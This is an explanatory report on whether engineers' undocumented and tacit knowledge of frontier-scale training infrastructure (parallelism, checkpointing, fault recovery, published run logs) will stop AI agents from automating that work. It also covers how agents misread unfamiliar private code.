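# Undocumented expertise in frontier-scale training infrastructure as a barrier to automating it

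## What do training engineers know that is not written down, and why might it block automation?

Training infrastructure is the software and working procedures used to train a model across many chips, including job scheduling, communication between chips, data loading, checkpoints and monitoring. Frontier-scale runs, which are the size that produces the strongest current models, use thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips. The AI labs that own these chips rely heavily on private software, and their engineers know a good deal about running it that appears in no public source. This undocumented expertise is held partly in private files and partly in people's heads.

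Engineers' unwritten knowledge has become a subject of dispute because labs want agents to take over more of the work of building AI. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and search. Agents learned to program mostly from public code, so some people conclude that they will get stuck on training infrastructure. Others reply that a lab can remove this obstacle fairly quickly by showing its agents the private systems or training them on the private code.

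### One large run, from launch to final checkpoint

Few companies have described a very large run in as much detail as Meta did for Llama 3 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That run is now dated. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), an account of a Swiss run on up to 4,096 chips, mentions announced data centres on the scale of 100,000 chips. The job still has the same parts, though.

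Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Pre-training, the first and longest phase of training, repeats one operation. The model receives text cut into short pieces called tokens and predicts each next token. The software calculates how to shift every parameter to make the prediction a little better (the list of shifts is the gradient) and applies the shifts. Meta trained the model this way on 15.6 trillion tokens, using up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips.

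A launch begins with the scheduler, the program that decides which servers a job gets and starts the training code on each one. The choice of servers affects how fast the job trains. Meta's cluster had eight pods of 3,072 chips, each made up of 192 racks with two eight-chip servers per rack. Servers in the same pod could communicate at full speed, but the links between pods could carry only about a seventh of the traffic that the servers could generate. A scheduler that scatters a job carelessly across pods therefore slows every training step.

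Once the job is running, each chip computes its share of a step, and the chips then pool results through collective operations, in which every chip in a group contributes a piece and receives the combined result. No chip can start the next step early, so one that slows down without failing can hold back thousands. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures in pre-training, covers the worse case, where one stalled process idles every process that depends on it, in runs that can occupy a cluster for months.

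Chips fail, so the job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume. On Meta's run, all the chips wrote their data at once, between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes each, which briefly saturated the storage system. Saving more often takes more time but loses less work at each failure. The usual way to choose the interval, T, is the Young–Daly formula, T ≈ √(2 × C × M), where C is how long a checkpoint holds up training and M is the average time between failures. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If a checkpoint held up training for one minute (an assumed figure), the formula would give an interval of about 19 minutes. Coles and colleagues used the same formula for their model, Apertus, and saved every 250 steps.

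After a failure, a person or a program has to decide how to restart the job. A crashed process can often just start again, but a faulty chip has to be removed first, or the job will crash again in the same place. Meta automated most of this. In those 54 days, its run stopped 466 times, counting planned stops, and needed significant manual intervention only three times. More than 90% of the elapsed time went into useful training. The Swiss team also had to work within a shared supercomputer's time limits. Shortly before a job's time ran out, the scheduler signaled it to save a last checkpoint and stop, and the next job in the chain continued from there.

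During the run, engineers watch the model's error and tokens per second, and try to trace any drop in speed to a cause. This is hard because a broken link between two chips may show up only as a calculation that never finishes, with no error code. Meta kept a rolling record of every communication event so that its engineers could check what was happening when a run stopped.

The recipe also changes during the run. Meta raised the amount of text per step twice and adjusted the mix of training data. Near the end, it lengthened the passages the model could take in from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, in six stages over about 800 billion training tokens. It then lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step shifts the parameters, to zero while feeding in more high-quality data. The final model was an average of several checkpoints from this last phase.

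Run management means launching, watching, repairing, restarting and stopping a run. *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (Xi, Lao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba and three universities, describes it as a loop. Engineers study the measurements from a run, write an improvement, try it on a few chips, and add it to the live job at a checkpoint or restart. If the run gets worse, they go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again.

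### How 16,384 chips share one model

At two bytes per parameter, the 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, but an H100 holds only 80. So the engineers need a parallelism scheme, which is a plan for dividing the model and its training data among the chips. There are three main ways to divide them.

Data parallelism runs several copies of the model, each on different text, and combines their gradients at the end of each step. Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into consecutive stages, each of which passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the large tables of numbers within a single layer across several chips, which do that layer's arithmetic together and exchange partial results.

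Meta used all three. For the main part of the run on 16,384 chips it arranged them as 128 data-parallel copies, each copy split over 16 pipeline stages, each stage made of 8 chips sharing the work by tensor parallelism: 128 × 16 × 8 = 16,384. A single step looked like this:

- The job took 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens each, about 16.8 million tokens, and gave every copy 16 passages.
- Within a copy, the 126 layers went to the 16 stages. That works out at eight layers per stage, except for the first and last, which got seven because they also had to turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into predictions.
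- The eight chips of a stage worked on each of its layers together.
- When all 128 copies had finished, they combined their gradients and the parameters moved.

(Meta's version of data parallelism was a little more economical than this. It also divided the stored parameters and gradients among the copies, and each chip fetched the pieces it lacked when it needed them.)

The factor of 8 comes from the hardware. Chips that share a layer exchange data constantly, so they need the fastest links, which run inside a server of eight chips. The copies can tolerate slower communication, so they can sit far apart. Coles and colleagues used the same reasoning to fix their tensor factor at 4 on machines with four chips each.

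An engineer who left out the pipeline stages would have 2,048 copies of the model on the same chips, each copy with 8 chips and 640 gigabytes of memory. The parameters alone need 810 gigabytes, so the job would fail before its first step. A tensor factor of 16 with 8 pipeline stages also uses all 16,384 chips, and the model fits. But each group of 16 chips would span two servers, so the exchanges inside every layer would have to cross the slower network between them. The run would work, but more slowly and with no error message.

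Pipeline stages sit idle while the line fills and empties, and this idle time is called the "bubble". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the ratio of idle time to working time as (P − 1) / (V × M), where P is the number of stages, M is the number of small batches that go down the line, and V is the number of separate chunks of layers each stage handles in turn. With 16 stages, 16 small batches and one chunk, the ratio is 15/16, so stages would idle for almost as long as they work. With four chunks it falls to 15/64, or 23%, but the stages have to communicate more. Even with a well-tuned layout, Meta's chips used 43% of their theoretical peak on the model's own arithmetic in a run with 8,192 chips, and 41% with 16,384.

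Engineers do test layouts on a few chips first, but Xi and colleagues explain why these tests are of limited use. A test on fewer chips has to shrink at least one of the factors, which changes the memory use and communication that the test was supposed to measure. Rare faults are also harder to find at small scale. If a bug crashes one process in a thousand at startup, a job on 8 chips will hit it less than 1% of the time, and a job on 4,096 chips will hit it about 98% of the time. The Swiss team found a bug like this in an Nvidia compiler library. It was hard to reproduce in tests, but it made a failed launch nearly certain at full scale.

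### Four kinds of undocumented expertise

Undocumented expertise includes kinds of knowledge that an agent might acquire in very different ways, so it helps to separate them. The examples below were undocumented when engineers first needed them, but their teams later published them. The examples therefore leave out anything the labs still keep private.

Some expertise is written down but kept private, in a company's source code, configuration files, design documents and incident reports. Meta's engineers, for instance, built one tool to estimate how much memory a layout would need and another to predict its speed, and used both to choose among layouts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes roughly what the tools do, but an employee could also read their code.

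Other expertise exists only as evidence in logs and chat, and nobody has written down the conclusion. On the Swiss cluster, some version combinations of two pieces of communication software made exchanges between chips unstable and restarts slow or unreliable. Until somebody lists the combinations that work, the information is spread across the logs of jobs that ran well and jobs that didn't, and any messages the engineers on duty sent each other about the problem.

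Other expertise is unwritten but explainable. Meta's training run slowed by 1–2% around midday because heat made the chips lower their speed. A newcomer might spend an afternoon looking for a fault, but a colleague who had seen the slowdown before could explain it in one sentence if the newcomer thought to ask.

The remaining kind is tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder uses but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that we can pick a familiar face out of a thousand, usually without being able to say how. The sociologist Harry Collins found something similar among physicists. For *The TEA Set* (1974), he interviewed people at seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser, which a Canadian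 laboratory had announced in 1970. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. Those who got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on somebody from it. One reason, he said in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), was that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, which a circuit diagram doesn't show. People who worked from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long for the laser to fire.

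In training infrastructure, the knowledge most likely to be tacit is judgement about a live run. Coles and colleagues write that once their run was stable, much of the work lay in telling normal variation from the start of a failure, and intervening before the job had wasted a lot of computing time. An experienced engineer may see a metric fluctuate and decide not to intervene. The engineer can probably give a reason for that decision, but the reason may not be enough for someone else to make the next one.

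Some tacit knowledge can become explainable, however. The short wire stopped being mysterious as soon as somebody noticed it. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, listed five sorts of knowledge that pass between scientists by personal contact, several of which can be explained once someone asks the right question. A scientist may not think to mention a variable that a colleague focuses on, or may do something important out of habit without realising that it matters. At the other extreme are abilities like forming a correct sentence in one's native language, which people pick up by immersion and mostly cannot explain. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, distinguish more sharply between tacit knowledge that a new question brings out and a kind that is destroyed by being stated. Their example of the second is Polanyi's pianist,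 who falters when he attends to his fingers. It is still unclear how much of run management is like the pianist's skill, and much of the dispute over automation depends on the answer.

### The barrier argument

The argument that undocumented expertise will block automation goes as follows.

1. Running training at frontier scale requires undocumented expertise.
2. The public data from which agents learned lacks that expertise.
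3. Agents cannot acquire it in any other way at reasonable cost.
4. Therefore the automation of AI development stalls at training infrastructure.

The Swiss run is good evidence for premise 1. Its engineers started from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's public training framework, and had a supercomputer full of suitable chips. They still had to discover that a default Linux memory setting, helpful to most programs, consistently slowed theirs. A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing servers. Kernel developers had patched it in 2022, but the newest kernel the centre had validated still contained it. Another fault delayed small control messages whenever the network was busy. None of this concerned the model's design, and much of it was specific to one combination of hardware and software.

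The obvious reason for premise 2 is competition, since a lab that knows how to keep a huge training run going gains little by telling its rivals. But even published work leaves things out. One of the laser builders told Collins that a published article contains enough to prove that you have done the thing and "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, by Georgescu and Narayanamurti, compares scientific knowledge to an iceberg. Published papers are the tip, lab notebooks, technical reports and logs are below the waterline and hard to find, and what people remember is deeper still. Failures and dead ends mostly survive only in memory, and some of that memory is lost when a person leaves.

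The argument depends most on premise 3. The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a general case for it in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026). A language model picks up hunches and half-formed patterns during training, but its parameters are then frozen. An agent can keep what it learns on the job only in its input, which holds up to about a million tokens for leading models, and in notes for its next session. When a session ends, it loses anything it learned there but cannot put into words. Lee recalls that as a Google intern in 2010, he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to an internal database.

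Other papers attribute the problem to how organisations store knowledge. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on agents in company software work, argues that an autonomous agent cannot access knowledge that requires on-the-spot interpretation or membership of a social group unless somebody encodes it for the agent. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes a way for AI systems to share know-how between colleagues. It uses a later scheme of Collins's that divides tacit knowledge into relational (bound up with a person's own work and dealings with others), somatic (bodily skill) and collective (held by a group), and claims that AI memory can begin to approximate only the relational kind.

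Practicing this work also requires scarce hardware. An agent that writes ordinary software can run the tests, fail and try again in seconds. Xi and colleagues report that most chips at companies that train large models are busy with production runs, leaving engineers hundreds or even tens for development and debugging. To reproduce a fault that appears only at scale, a team sometimes has to take over the entire production cluster. Few labs would lend an agent that much hardware to learn by trial and error.

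### The reply, premise by premise

The reply to premise 1 is that engineers keep building their expertise into tools, so it doesn't have to stay in the head of any person or AI. Meta's restart software did most of the repair work on Llama 3 405B. After the Apertus run, the Swiss centre began turning its experts' diagnostic habits into simple scores that show less experienced users whether the chips are working at capacity. Some of what experts pass on may also be unnecessary. Among the laser builders, Collins found one laboratory that could not machine its electrodes to the precise curve it believed essential. Yet another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. An agent might likewise achieve a stable run using a method that no engineer would have taught it.

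The reply to premise 2 is that the public record keeps growing, since some teams now publish run logs and playbooks, and that it matters less than it seems, since the missing records are sitting on the lab's own disks. Even the laser literature improved. By the time Collins wrote, one article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. (The first laboratory to follow it began by telephoning the authors, which a defender of the barrier will enjoy.)

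The proposed answer to premise 3 differs for each of the four kinds of expertise. Private code and documents are the easy case because the lab can give them to the agent. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, quotes Anthropic's description of new data scientists on its infrastructure team, who give the coding agent Claude Code their entire codebase and have it explain how the data systems depend on one another. This example shows an agent helping people understand private infrastructure, but not running it. A lab can also train a model on its private code, as Google has done. For logs and chat, the remedy is retrieval, which means finding the relevant records and placing them in the model's input while it works. For expertise that people could explain but haven't written down, somebody has to ask them, or an agent has to take notes whenever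 an engineer corrects it.

The proposal for capturing tacit knowledge is to learn from what experts do rather than from their explanations. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an economic account in which the firm gains a training example each time an expert resolves a case that an agent could not handle, and the agent gradually absorbs the expert's intuition. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports using language models to infer know-how from experts' behaviour and explain it to novices.

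*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of people's shared judgement written criteria fail to capture. It compared models that scored each text against written criteria with a model trained directly on the texts and the human verdicts, such as whether a software project accepted a proposed code change. In software engineering, written criteria missed 8–28% of the measured shared preference, depending on the task. This suggests that instructions and notes leave something out even in software, but also that training on examples can recover some of it. The paper does not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, and judging a finished code change is very different from keeping a training run going on 16,384 chips.

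The part of premise 3 about cost can be answered separately. Lee grants that an agent reads in seconds what takes a person hours, and can go through hundreds of rounds of reading and acting while a person completes one. Practice may also get cheaper. Xi and colleagues built a system that runs a few real chips and replays the behaviour of the rest from a recording. It can imitate a cluster of up to 8,192 chips with fewer than 1% of them, and its estimates of the time per training step were off by 0.58% on average. They built it for human engineers, but an agent could practise on it too.

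Even if the premises hold for some part of the work, the conclusion that automation "stalls" may be too strong. Engineers could keep that part and occasionally correct the agents, which would do the rest. The experts at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about where such a process ends. Those with strong opinions expected either rapid progress to a high degree of automation or a much earlier plateau. A defender of the barrier argument can reply that occasional correction works only if the agent, or somebody, notices in time that a correction is needed. The largest Apertus run alone used over 6 million chip-hours, and its engineers found noticing in time the hardest part to hand over to a script.

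## How much of this expertise is already public, and how fast does the rest spread?

Premise 2 of the barrier argument is that the public data agents learned from lacks the expertise needed for frontier-scale training. Engineers have made much the same complaint. *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, published by Hugging Face and written by the team that trained the open language model BLOOM, says the "hidden knowledge" of how to train such models rarely gets any attention. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) observes that technical reports mostly compared models and left out the systems used to train them. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* says the know-how is spread over disconnected papers and "often private codebases". But all three documents aim to fill this gap, and documents like them now cover a lot of this expertise.

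### Logbooks and papers from 2022 to 2024

The oldest records are out of date because labs have since replaced the chips and many of the methods. They have also been online the longest, so today's agents were probably trained on them.

In late 2021 Meta trained OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model, on roughly 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It then released all its development notes, including the full day-to-day logbook, as announced in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, cites Meta's records for more than 40 interruptions in two weeks. Slides on sam.onl (2026) list 35 manual restarts and more than 100 cycled servers. According to *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, the logbook is 114 pages long and the job was up only about 52–59% of the time. A log like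 this is as close as most outsiders will get to watching run management, but it shows people doing by hand much of what software did for Llama 3 405B.

BLOOM went further and was trained in public. BigScience (2022), the open collaboration behind it, started training on 11 March 2022 on 416 A100 chips of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, and provided a live dashboard, intermediate checkpoints and an email address for questions. The project's notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, include a command for following the training log, which the team synced to a public server every hour. They also cover a trial model with 104 billion parameters and unusually wide layers, which the team trained to learn how to deal with instabilities. Few companies would spend that much computing time on a model they did not intend to use and then publish the log.

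*MegaScale*, a paper from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, describes training at a larger scale. ByteDance's engineers started from Megatron-LM, the public Nvidia framework that the Swiss team also used, and trained a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 chips. Megatron-LM alone reached 41.2% of the chips' theoretical peak performance, and ByteDance's version reached 55.2%. The paper explains in some detail where the gain came from, and several of its lessons are of the kind assumed missing in premise 2.

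One lesson concerns startup, when the chips set up groups for exchanging data. On 2,048 chips, this took the public software 1,047 seconds. Jiang and colleagues found that the processes were queuing for a small database that handled one request at a time, and a faster database cut the time to 361 seconds. They also found that every process was repeatedly waiting for all the others unnecessarily, and reordering the setup cut the time to under 5 seconds.

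Another example concerns a run that slowed down a little with every step. The engineers timed each part of the code and found that the chips' calculations took no longer than before, so the extra time had to be in communication. The network was fine, so they suspected that some chips were starting a shared operation late and making the rest wait. A small experiment confirmed that the chips were drifting out of sync. The engineers traced the drift to irregular interruptions from a few code segments, including garbage collection, in which a program stops to clear memory it no longer needs. After they changed or removed those segments, the slowdown went away.

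The paper reports that ByteDance's long production run on more than 10,000 chips restarted over 100 times, and that software found and fixed more than 90% of the faults. It omits the details a competitor might most want, describing the model only as a "proprietary model" with hundreds of billions of parameters and leaving out its data recipe.

### What breaks, in 2024 and in 2026

Meta published a cause for each of the 419 unexpected interruptions in its Llama 3 run. Its later paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), lists 678 interruptions from a recurring training job on about 32,000 chips.

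| Cause | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, up to 16,384 chips | Salpekar and colleagues, about 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chip | 148 (35%) | 50 (7%) |
| The chip's high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17%) | 155 (23%) |
| Devices on a server's internal PCIe links | no separate row | 122 (18%) |
| Software bug | 54 (13%) | 48 (7%) |
| Network switch or cable | 35 (8%) | 36 (5%) |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 (8%) | 42 (6%) |
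| Communication timeout | 7 (2%) | 61 (9%) |
| Silent data corruption | 6 (1%) | 37 (5%), with other numerical errors |
| Solid-state drive | 3 (1%) | 30 (4%) |
| Everything else | 62 (15%) | 97 (14%) |

(The percentages here follow from the counts. The Llama 3 paper prints 30.1% for faulty chips, which does not match 148 out of 419.)

Knowing the 2024 figures would have led someone to expect the wrong faults two years later. Faulty chips were the top cause of interruptions until Meta's engineers dealt with specific failure modes and began to isolate misbehaving chips aggressively, after which memory faults became the top cause. PCIe problems were no longer negligible, and a firmware bug was making more and more drives fail. The overall rate seems to have improved as well. The later job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 if all 2,048 of its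 servers were in use throughout.

Meta's automation dealt with most of these faults. The hard cases were numerical errors, including silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong number and reports no error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites an estimate by Google that silent data corruption happened every week or two during Gemini training. Meta's 37 interruptions of this kind came from only seven servers, but finding the cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

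They then turned the method into a test. The software trains repeatedly on one server with the same data and every source of variation switched off, so the runs should produce identical checkpoints. A server whose checkpoints differ is faulty. The paper names the settings to switch off, so another team could build the same test.

Salpekar and colleagues also describe how restarting the whole job after each failure, which hardly matters at 32,000 chips, becomes a severe problem at 100,000. Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, and a full restart took up to 10 minutes, leaving as little as 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%. The job holds many copies of the model, each on thousands of chips, so Meta now restarts only the copy that includes the failed server while the others keep training. The returning copy loads a recent checkpoint, contributes a gradient of zero to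 the step it missed, and receives the same combined result as the other copies, which brings it back in line with them. In a test on 98,000 chips, the stall fell to 3 minutes and Meta put effective training time at 80%. Meta checked the effect on model quality only at 256 chips and extrapolated to larger scales.

This discloses far more than anything from 2024, and it covers a job six times the size of the Llama 3 run. Another ByteDance paper, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), describes a three-month job on 9,600 chips that spent 97% of its time on useful training. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), ByteDance's system detects failures that produce no error message by checking for a fivefold jump in the model's error or its gradients, which an experienced engineer might once have spotted by eye.

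### Playbooks, released code and courses

Incident records describe what went wrong on one cluster, while playbooks are meant to teach the general method, and the public ones cover parallelism schemes well. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, ran more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 chips for its *Ultra-Scale Playbook*, which also explains how to calculate memory needs. In a common setup, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for its working value, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the running averages used by the update rule. A model with 405 billion parameters therefore needs 6,480 gigabytes, eight times the 810 that its parameters occupy alone. One copy of it fills at least 81 H100 chips unless the copies share some of the storage.

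Google DeepMind staff published a similar book in 2025, *How to Scale Your Model*, which focuses on Google's JAX programming library and TPU chips. It teaches readers to estimate how long a given layout will take to run, based on a chip's speed, memory and connections, and uses Llama 3 as a worked example. It is a textbook and doesn't include a log of a Google training run.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek described a training run on 2,048 chips in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, and in early 2025 it published working code for a pipeline schedule, a communication library and a file system. It did not release the internal framework that joins them. The report covers the final design but has little on how DeepSeek arrived at it, and its widely repeated cost figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs.

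Even fault handling is now taught in open classes. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a class given at the US government's Argonne National Laboratory in August 2026, included about an hour on keeping a training run going, covering topics such as checkpoints and automatic restarts.

### One bug, from symptom to fix

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) gives one of the fullest public accounts of a single fault. The company was training SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 384 chips and planned to use 11 trillion tokens.

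For two days, the model's error fell and its benchmark scores rose. At around 1 trillion tokens, the team compared it with saved checkpoints from an earlier model, SmolLM2. SmolLM2 had scored higher at the same stage, even though it had only 1.7 billion parameters and a weaker mix of training data.

The engineers had already tested each change to the model's design and data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious untested difference was tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips. SmolLM2 had fit on one chip, but SmolLM3 needed two. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with all of SmolLM3's settings, once with the layers split and once without. The split version had higher error and lower benchmark scores.

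They then compared the parameters of the two versions and found the cause. Training software fills a new model with random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. Both chips in each pair were using the same seed, so the halves of each split layer started out correlated instead of independent, and the model learned less efficiently. Within a day of noticing the gap, the engineers fixed the bug by adding each chip's position in its pair to the seed, which took a couple of lines of code. The split and unsplit versions then matched. After further checks, the engineers restarted the run from the beginning.

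The bug had gone undetected in all the small tests because they also used tensor parallelism. Every version the engineers compared had the same flaw, so the comparisons looked sensible.

This account contains several lessons that an agent can read as easily as a person can. Chips that share a layer need different seeds. Tests that all use the same software cannot reveal a flaw in that software. A falling error is weak evidence that a run is going well unless there is something to compare it with. The team noticed the problem because it had its private old checkpoints and a sense of how fast the scores should have been rising. A record can partly replace even that sense. Hugging Face advises teams without an earlier model of their own to ask the developers of an open model for intermediate checkpoints.

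The same playbook also describes how its engineers first blamed the hardware when SmolLM3's speed collapsed. Slow storage did explain part of the slowdown, but the remaining drops appeared on any single server they tried. They found the cause only after they shortened the planned run and the drops shrank. Their data-loading software was building an index that grew with the number of training steps, so no short test would have exposed the problem.

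### What stays private

The detailed records mostly come from small runs. SmolLM3 used 384 chips, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) has a table of hardware failures from a 480-chip run in which something broke almost every week. Marin, an open lab led from Stanford, published a predicted final loss of 2.252 before launching a run, and the finished model reached a lower loss (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). This is unusually open, but the run used about 10²³ arithmetic operations, while Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 380 times as many. Complete logbooks are rare for runs of any size, as the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Spanish-led models, points out.

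New faults may keep appearing as training runs grow. In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a practitioner whether runs fail in a handful of ways that a lab can learn once, or whether each new scale brings new kinds of failure. The practitioner expected new kinds. This is one person's opinion, but Meta's restart problem at 100,000 chips is an example of a new failure at a larger scale.

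Public knowledge of hardware also lags behind its use. When ByteDance described its cluster of Nvidia's Ampere chips in February 2024, it was already building clusters with the next generation, Hopper. The first organisations to install a new chip discover its faults, and others read about them later, if at all.

Some of the missing knowledge is specific to one company's systems, so publishing it would help few outsiders. *L4* (2025) sorts 428 training failures on one company's platform by cause. Hardware faults were the most common, followed by users' mistakes in their configurations, code and scripts. An agent that had read every public paper would still have to learn how that company's configuration files work.

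Failed attempts and the reasons for choices are the hardest to find. Lewis Tunstall, who works on language models at Hugging Face, says in the abstract of his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered "never make it into the final paper". Marin is again the exception, and its retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model describes the failed attempts one by one.

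That run had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Marin's engineers asked around, and some people told them the run was doomed while others thought the spikes looked acceptable. They tried three ways of limiting or skipping unusually large updates, but the spikes continued and became unmanageable after 80,000 steps. Rebuilding the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that computes the updates, helped for a few thousand steps. Switching to a different optimizer also failed to stop them. The spikes stopped when the engineers added a step called QK-Norm, which rescales some of the numbers the model uses to relate one token to another. The change set the model back briefly, but it returned to its expected course within about 10 billion tokens, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

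The engineers had known about QK-Norm from the start from other teams' reports, which recommended it for large models. They left it out because a smaller model and a larger trial run had both been stable without it, a decision they attributed to "some hubris". This counts against the view that publication settles premise 2, since the team tried five other remedies before one it had already read about.

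Meta trained the much larger Llama 3 405B without QK-Norm and reported few loss spikes. Marin's engineers could only suggest that the right settings might make QK-Norm unnecessary, because Meta's publications didn't identify those settings.

### How know-how moves between organisations

Publication is one way this expertise spreads, and its speed varies. ByteDance had more than 10,000 chips in its largest production cluster for language models by September 2023 and published the *MegaScale* paper five months later. Meta described training on 16,384 chips in July 2024 and on about 100,000 in February 2026. Although these delays are short compared with a career, they are long compared with the life of a chip generation.

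Expertise can spread faster when people change employers than through publication. Evidence is scarce because companies rarely say what a new recruit taught them, but Meta's 100,000-chip paper lists two of its 23 authors under other companies. Kenny Yu appears under Thinking Machines, an AI startup, and Sergey Edunov under Genesis Molecular AI. They probably did this work at Meta and then moved. If so, their new employers hired people who know more about the system than the paper contains, including what the team tried and dropped.

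Companies try to stop know-how from leaving in written form. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers, including material on the software that coordinates thousands of chips. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The case is evidence that valuable training know-how exists in files that one person can copy. It doesn't show whether a rival could have built a working cluster from those files, and the laser builders whom Collins interviewed would have doubted it.

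The most encouraging evidence for the reply to premise 2 comes from developers who caught up. ByteDance began with public software and improved on it. Hugging Face lists Nvidia's Nemotron and Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, among the models trained with Megatron-LM. Kimi K2's developers also started from DeepSeek-V3's published design. The US company Arcee trained its largest model on 17 trillion tokens, more than Meta used for Llama 3 405B, without any loss spikes, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, which was a flagship project for Meta in 2024.

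Premise 2 is too strong, because an outsider can learn from public sources how to divide a model among chips, which faults to expect, how to recover from most of them, and how to track down several of the strange ones. A weaker version, that public data lacks the newest know-how about the largest runs and the knowledge specific to each lab, still holds.

However, the catching-up cases are weaker evidence about agents than they appear. None of these technical reports lists the engineers' previous employers, so an outsider can't tell how much a team learned by reading, how much it gained by hiring and how much it worked out again for itself. Each team also had a cluster to practise on. Hugging Face calls training language models a "learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Even Marin, which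 had plenty of open code to consult, added one of its safeguards only after a tip from Luca Soldaini, a researcher outside the project, although the safeguard was already in the public code of OLMo, another open model.

An engineer who changes jobs takes tacit knowledge along, and can recognize from a colleague's description that a run "looks wrong". An agent starts with what people have written down, but it can have read all of it, from the OPT logbook to Meta's latest fault table, which hardly any engineer has time to do. Marin's experience with QK-Norm suggests that it's possible to have read the solution and still not think of it when a run starts to go wrong.

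## How do agents perform on code and conventions absent from their training data?

Marin's engineers knew that QK-Norm existed, but an agent working inside a lab will meet functions, tools and rules that it has never read about. The barrier argument is strongest here as a claim about generalisation, which means applying what a model learned from one set of examples to cases unlike them. A model that has read millions of public programs has learned both how to program and what public programs usually look like. Both kinds of knowledge help on public code, but the second may mislead the model on private code, in which case a high score on public code would overstate what the agent can do in a lab.

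Even an agent with permission to open every file can go wrong, because nothing prompts it to check what its training seems to have covered already.

### Familiar names, different behaviour

Unfamiliar function names and build rules (the steps that turn source code into a running program) slow an agent down, but it can usually tell that it needs to look them up. An internal function that shares its name with a public one is more dangerous because the agent may not realize that it needs to check.

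Suppose a lab's training code has a function called all_reduce that averages the gradients from all the copies of the model. PyTorch, the public library behind much open training code, has a function of the same name that adds them up by default, so programmers who want the average divide the sum by the number of copies. An agent that assumes the lab's function works like PyTorch's would divide again, and on a job with 128 copies every gradient would be 128 times too small.

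The mistake doesn't cause a crash, and a quick test with one copy passes because the sum and the average are equal. The most common optimizers largely cancel out the overall size of the gradients, so the model may keep learning at nearly its normal speed. But many runs also have a safeguard that shrinks any gradient above a fixed limit, and gradients this small will almost never reach it. The team may discover the problem only when the run has a loss spike that the safeguard should have prevented. The agent could have avoided the mistake by spending a few seconds reading the function's source.

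In experiments, models have misused an unfamiliar library, sometimes even when given descriptions of the functions they needed. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two Python libraries that first appeared in 2024, after the models had probably finished training. In one task using ndonnx, a library for arrays of numbers, the model had a description of every function it needed but called "where" with one argument instead of three. In another, it skipped a conversion that the description of "multiply" plainly required. *Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same library and found a model trying to take the length of an array type that has none, and calling a function named "average" that does not exist. All four calls are legal in NumPy, the standard public library for arrays in Python. Li, Chen and colleagues describe the length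 error as treating the array like an ordinary Python sequence, but NumPy habits would explain all four errors.

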